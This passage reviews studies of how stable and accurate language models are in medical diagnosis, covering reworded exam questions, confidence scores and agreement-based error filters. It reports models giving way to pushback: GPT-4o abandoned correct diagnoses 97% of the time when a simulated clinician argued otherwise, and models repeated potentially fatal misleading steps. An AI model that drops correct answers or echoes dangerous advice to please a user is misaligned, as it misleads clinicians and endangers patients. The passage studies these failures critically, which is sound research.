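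Clinicians graded 246 of the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale that runs from mild harm to death. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run and 5.3% in more than half of the runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run. A model might have suggested some of these steps without the clinician's list. Keeping only the steps that appear in most runs would remove most of the dangerous ones, but also about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

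A model that resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In a further test, a simulated clinician disputed the model's final diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible alternative, it abandoned the correct answer 97.0% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a correct answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted only 26% to 28% of valid corrections. GPT-5 would therefore score better than GPT-4o on a test that used only misleading arguments, but worse on one that used only valid corrections.

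Lopez and colleagues changed the prompt by describing the user as inexperienced, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure, or both. For GPT-5 without reasoning, the misleading list had lowered the share of answers with the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points. All three changes removed that loss and kept the benefit of the expert's list. They did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Of the steps that could cause death, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% at least once with the original prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new prompts.

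## Whether a stable answer is a correct one

The most stable model is often not the most accurate, so comparisons between models give doctors little reason to trust an answer because it stays the same when the record is changed. There is better evidence that a single model is right more often in cases where it gives the same answer for each version of the record, although it can also repeat an error every time.

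### Overlap, precision and recall in the side-effect study

The table ranks the seven models that Seah and colleagues tested, from 1 (highest) to 7, by their scores on free-form lists. Models with equal scores share a rank.

| Model | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
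| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For n models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For overlap and precision, the squared differences add up to 2.5, so ρ = 1 − 15/336, or 0.96. For overlap and recall they add up to 54.5, so ρ = 1 − 327/336, or 0.03. The models with more stable lists made fewer false claims, but they did not find more of the side effects.

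These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only seven models. Removing Gemma raises the correlation between overlap and recall from 0.03 to 0.64, but lowers the correlation between overlap and precision only slightly, to 0.93. The correlation with precision is also weaker, at 0.75, when the prompt asks for 20 to 30 items, mainly because Gemma still had the highest overlap even though most of its items were wrong.

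The pattern makes sense if a model can score well on overlap by naming only the obvious effects. Across the four prompts, Gemma named an average of 60% of the common effects, 32% of the uncommon ones, 21% of the rare ones and 20% of the extremely rare ones.

Suppose an answer key has eight common effects and 17 less common ones. A model includes each common effect in 90% of its lists and each of the others in 40%, and never writes anything wrong. Its recall is 56%, and the overlap between two of its lists is about 0.49. If the model stops mentioning the less common effects, the overlap rises to 0.82 and recall falls to 29%. Precision is 100% in both cases, so a clinic that measured only precision and overlap would not notice that about half of the useful content had gone.

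### Rewording exam questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, by Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, compares stability and accuracy in 16 small open models, nine of them trained on medical text. The researchers took 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (US medical licensing questions) and DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering the sentences.

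They then removed rewrites that might have changed the meaning. Three language models trained to judge whether one text implies another compared each rewrite with its original, and at least two had to find that each text implied the other. That left 1,776 of the 2,000 rewrites. Two more language models and a clinician reviewed these, and the clinician made the final decision on those the models rejected. The final set has 1,761 rewrites, or about nine per question.

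The table gives the range across the 16 models for the study's three measures.

| Measure | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that changed the model's answer | 7–16% | 7–17% |
| Average change in the model's confidence | 0.04–0.07 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Questions with both a right and a wrong answer across all versions | 18–34% | 15–37% |

The worst-case measure in the last row is much higher than the one in the first row because each rewording is another chance for the answer to change. On DiagnosisQA, a single rewording changed LLaMA-3.1-8B's answer only 7% of the time, but for 20% of the questions the model was right on some versions and wrong on others.

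On MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the best worst-case score, 15% (lower is better), but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, got 72% right and had the worst score, 37%. The measure favours weak models because a model that gets every version of a question wrong counts as perfectly stable, even if it switches from one wrong option to another.

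On DiagnosisQA, the same biomedical model had the best worst-case score, 18%. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the worst-case measure is about 0.4 on MedQA, where more accurate models tended to be less stable, and about −0.3 on DiagnosisQA, where they tended to be more stable. With only 16 models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Someone choosing among these models could not have checked stability instead of accuracy.

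Training on medical text did not reliably help either. Alkaeed and colleagues made 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general counterpart. Only one showed a significant difference in how often answers changed, about as many as chance would produce, and in that comparison the medical model was less stable.

The format of the test limits how far these results apply to patient records. Software recorded whichever letter from A to E the model gave the highest probability, so the models did not write answers. This removes random variation between runs, so the rewording must have caused every change. But a model limited to five options has little room to vary its answer, and it cannot hedge or ask for more information. A free-text diagnosis could change in ways this test would miss.

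Most of the results also come from compressed versions of the models, which store each number with less precision to save memory. Alkaeed and colleagues reran eight of the models at full precision. On DiagnosisQA, the worst-case score of LLaMA-3.1-8B was 12% at full precision and 20% when compressed. A stability score therefore applies to the exact version tested, which published studies often don't report. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* checked 246 radiology studies against items from two reporting checklists, MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and only 41.1% gave the full prompts.

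### Whether confidence helps

Alkaeed and colleagues defined confidence as the probability that a model gives to its chosen option, and found that it was only weakly related to stability. Some models changed their answers often while their confidence barely moved, and others kept their answers while their confidence shifted.

A model's average confidence was not a good guide to its accuracy either. The correlation between the two was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA. Qwen2.5-3B had an average confidence of 0.90 on the original MedQA questions but got 40% of them right.

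These correlations compare one model with another. A doctor who already uses a particular model needs to know which of its answers to doubt, and the model's confidence can be more useful for that. Even a model that is far too confident overall can still be less confident when it is wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* measured how well token probabilities separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 0.87.

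In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig studied a different kind of consistency. They had ten models produce something that fits a concept, such as an example of it, and then judge whether their own output fits. The more consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for exam scores.

Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model repeated mistakes about that concept (p = 0.66), so the evidence rests on a comparison of only ten models. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their measure may partly capture a tendency to say yes, since a model that approves everything it wrote would look very consistent.

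### Identical diagnoses that moved after irrelevant additions

In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, through their public chat pages. Subedi wrote 52 clinical scenarios and made four versions of each by changing the wording or details such as the patient's country or age. Each model diagnosed every version three times, giving 624 answers per model. Each model's diagnoses were equivalent across all versions of every scenario.

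Subedi then picked ten scenarios at random and added details meant to be irrelevant, such as a patient's habit of collecting vintage teacups. ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in three of the ten and Gemini in four. Some changes were serious, including one from an urgent heart condition to a less urgent diagnosis.

With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% for ChatGPT and from 12% to 74% for Gemini. Each version ran only once, but answers in the first part were perfectly repeatable, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that some of the supposedly irrelevant additions may have been relevant. One patient's chest pain became "a balloon popping in my chest", which a doctor might take to mean that the pain began suddenly, a possible sign of a collapsed lung.

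Even so, the results show how much a stability score depends on the choice of edits. A hospital that saw only the first part of the study would have concluded that both models were completely stable. It would also have learned nothing about accuracy, because Subedi did not report how many of the repeated diagnoses were correct.

In a third part, Subedi added relevant information to two scenarios to make nine new versions. ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in seven of them and Gemini in five. Physicians judged some of these changes in diagnosis to be mistakes. For example, ChatGPT switched from acute bronchitis to an asthma attack because the patient had had asthma as a child.

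### Using disagreement to find likely errors

The case for trusting agreement is stronger when all the answers come from one model. In an early study, *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, one model was right on 66 of the 88 questions it answered reproducibly (75.0%) but only 5 of the 13 it answered inconsistently (38.5%).

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested whether consistent diagnoses are more likely to be correct, using 551 cases based on real hospital records. An AI agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and made a diagnosis, and the researchers ran each case five times. Agreement among the five diagnoses distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the model's own probabilities.

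When the researchers kept only cases with an agreement score of at least 0.90, 49.4% of the cases remained, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct. That is about 272 cases, with three errors among them. The agent made 52 errors in total, so about 49 were in the other 279 or so cases. A hospital that sent that second group to a doctor would have caught nearly all the errors, but the doctor would have had to review about half the patients.

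At least one of the "errors" with high agreement was probably correct. The agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, matching the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for it, so the record listed diverticulitis. However, every patient in this test had one of only seven conditions, and agreement may be less informative when there are many more possible diagnoses.

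Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied a similar filter to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the same model then grouped its answers by meaning. This approach comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The disagreement score is

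entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log₁₀ p)

where p is the share of the 15 answers in a group. The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 1.18 if all 15 differ. Wienholt and colleagues tried dropping every question that scored above 0.3. This is a fairly loose limit, since a model that gives one answer nine times and another six times scores 0.29 and still passes.

The filter kept 334 questions for GPT-4o and raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%. For GPT-4.1, it kept 499 questions. The summary reports that accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the detailed results work out to 68.3%, which matches the reported gain of 13.5 points.

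Much of the gain came from dropping hard questions. On questions about what kind of scan an image was, GPT-4.1 was already right 83.2% of the time, and the filter kept 115 of 125. On questions about what was abnormal in the image, it was right 12.8% of the time. The filter kept 31 of those 125, and only three of the answers it kept were correct, so agreement did not make GPT-4.1's answers to those questions more reliable. Agreement helped more on the 206 images with a confirmed diagnosis, where accuracy rose from 34.5% on all of them to 45.2% on the 126 that the filter kept.

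### Errors that repeat every time

A filter based on disagreement cannot catch an error that appears in every answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted such errors in a system that runs a small Qwen model eight times on each question. On MedQA, all eight first answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the eight answers agreed 29% of the time, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The reliability of a unanimous answer therefore depended on the question set.

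Eight answers from one model are not like eight independent opinions, because they share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. If m answers have a correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent answers. With eight answers and a correlation of 0.9, that is only 1.1. *Establishing best practices in large language model research* reanalysed a study that had treated repeated answers as independent. Allowing for the correlation cut the effective sample size more than 100-fold, and the study's main result was no longer statistically significant.

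Wang and colleagues tried to expose unanimous errors by having the model search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again. Across three sets of questions, this changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong majority answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. The search is a useful extra check, but it left about three-quarters or more of the wrong majority answers unchanged.

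Another check compares models' reasons as well as their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models and found that pairs of them gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the clinical concepts they cited had an average overlap of 0.088. For two lists of equal length, that means about 16% of the concepts are shared. The models that agreed may have chosen the same answer for different reasons, or some of their stated reasons may have had little to do with how they chose it.

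A consistent error is dangerous if a doctor accepts it. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had received training in AI. The trial did not test whether physicians would have been more careful if the model had given them a different answer each time.
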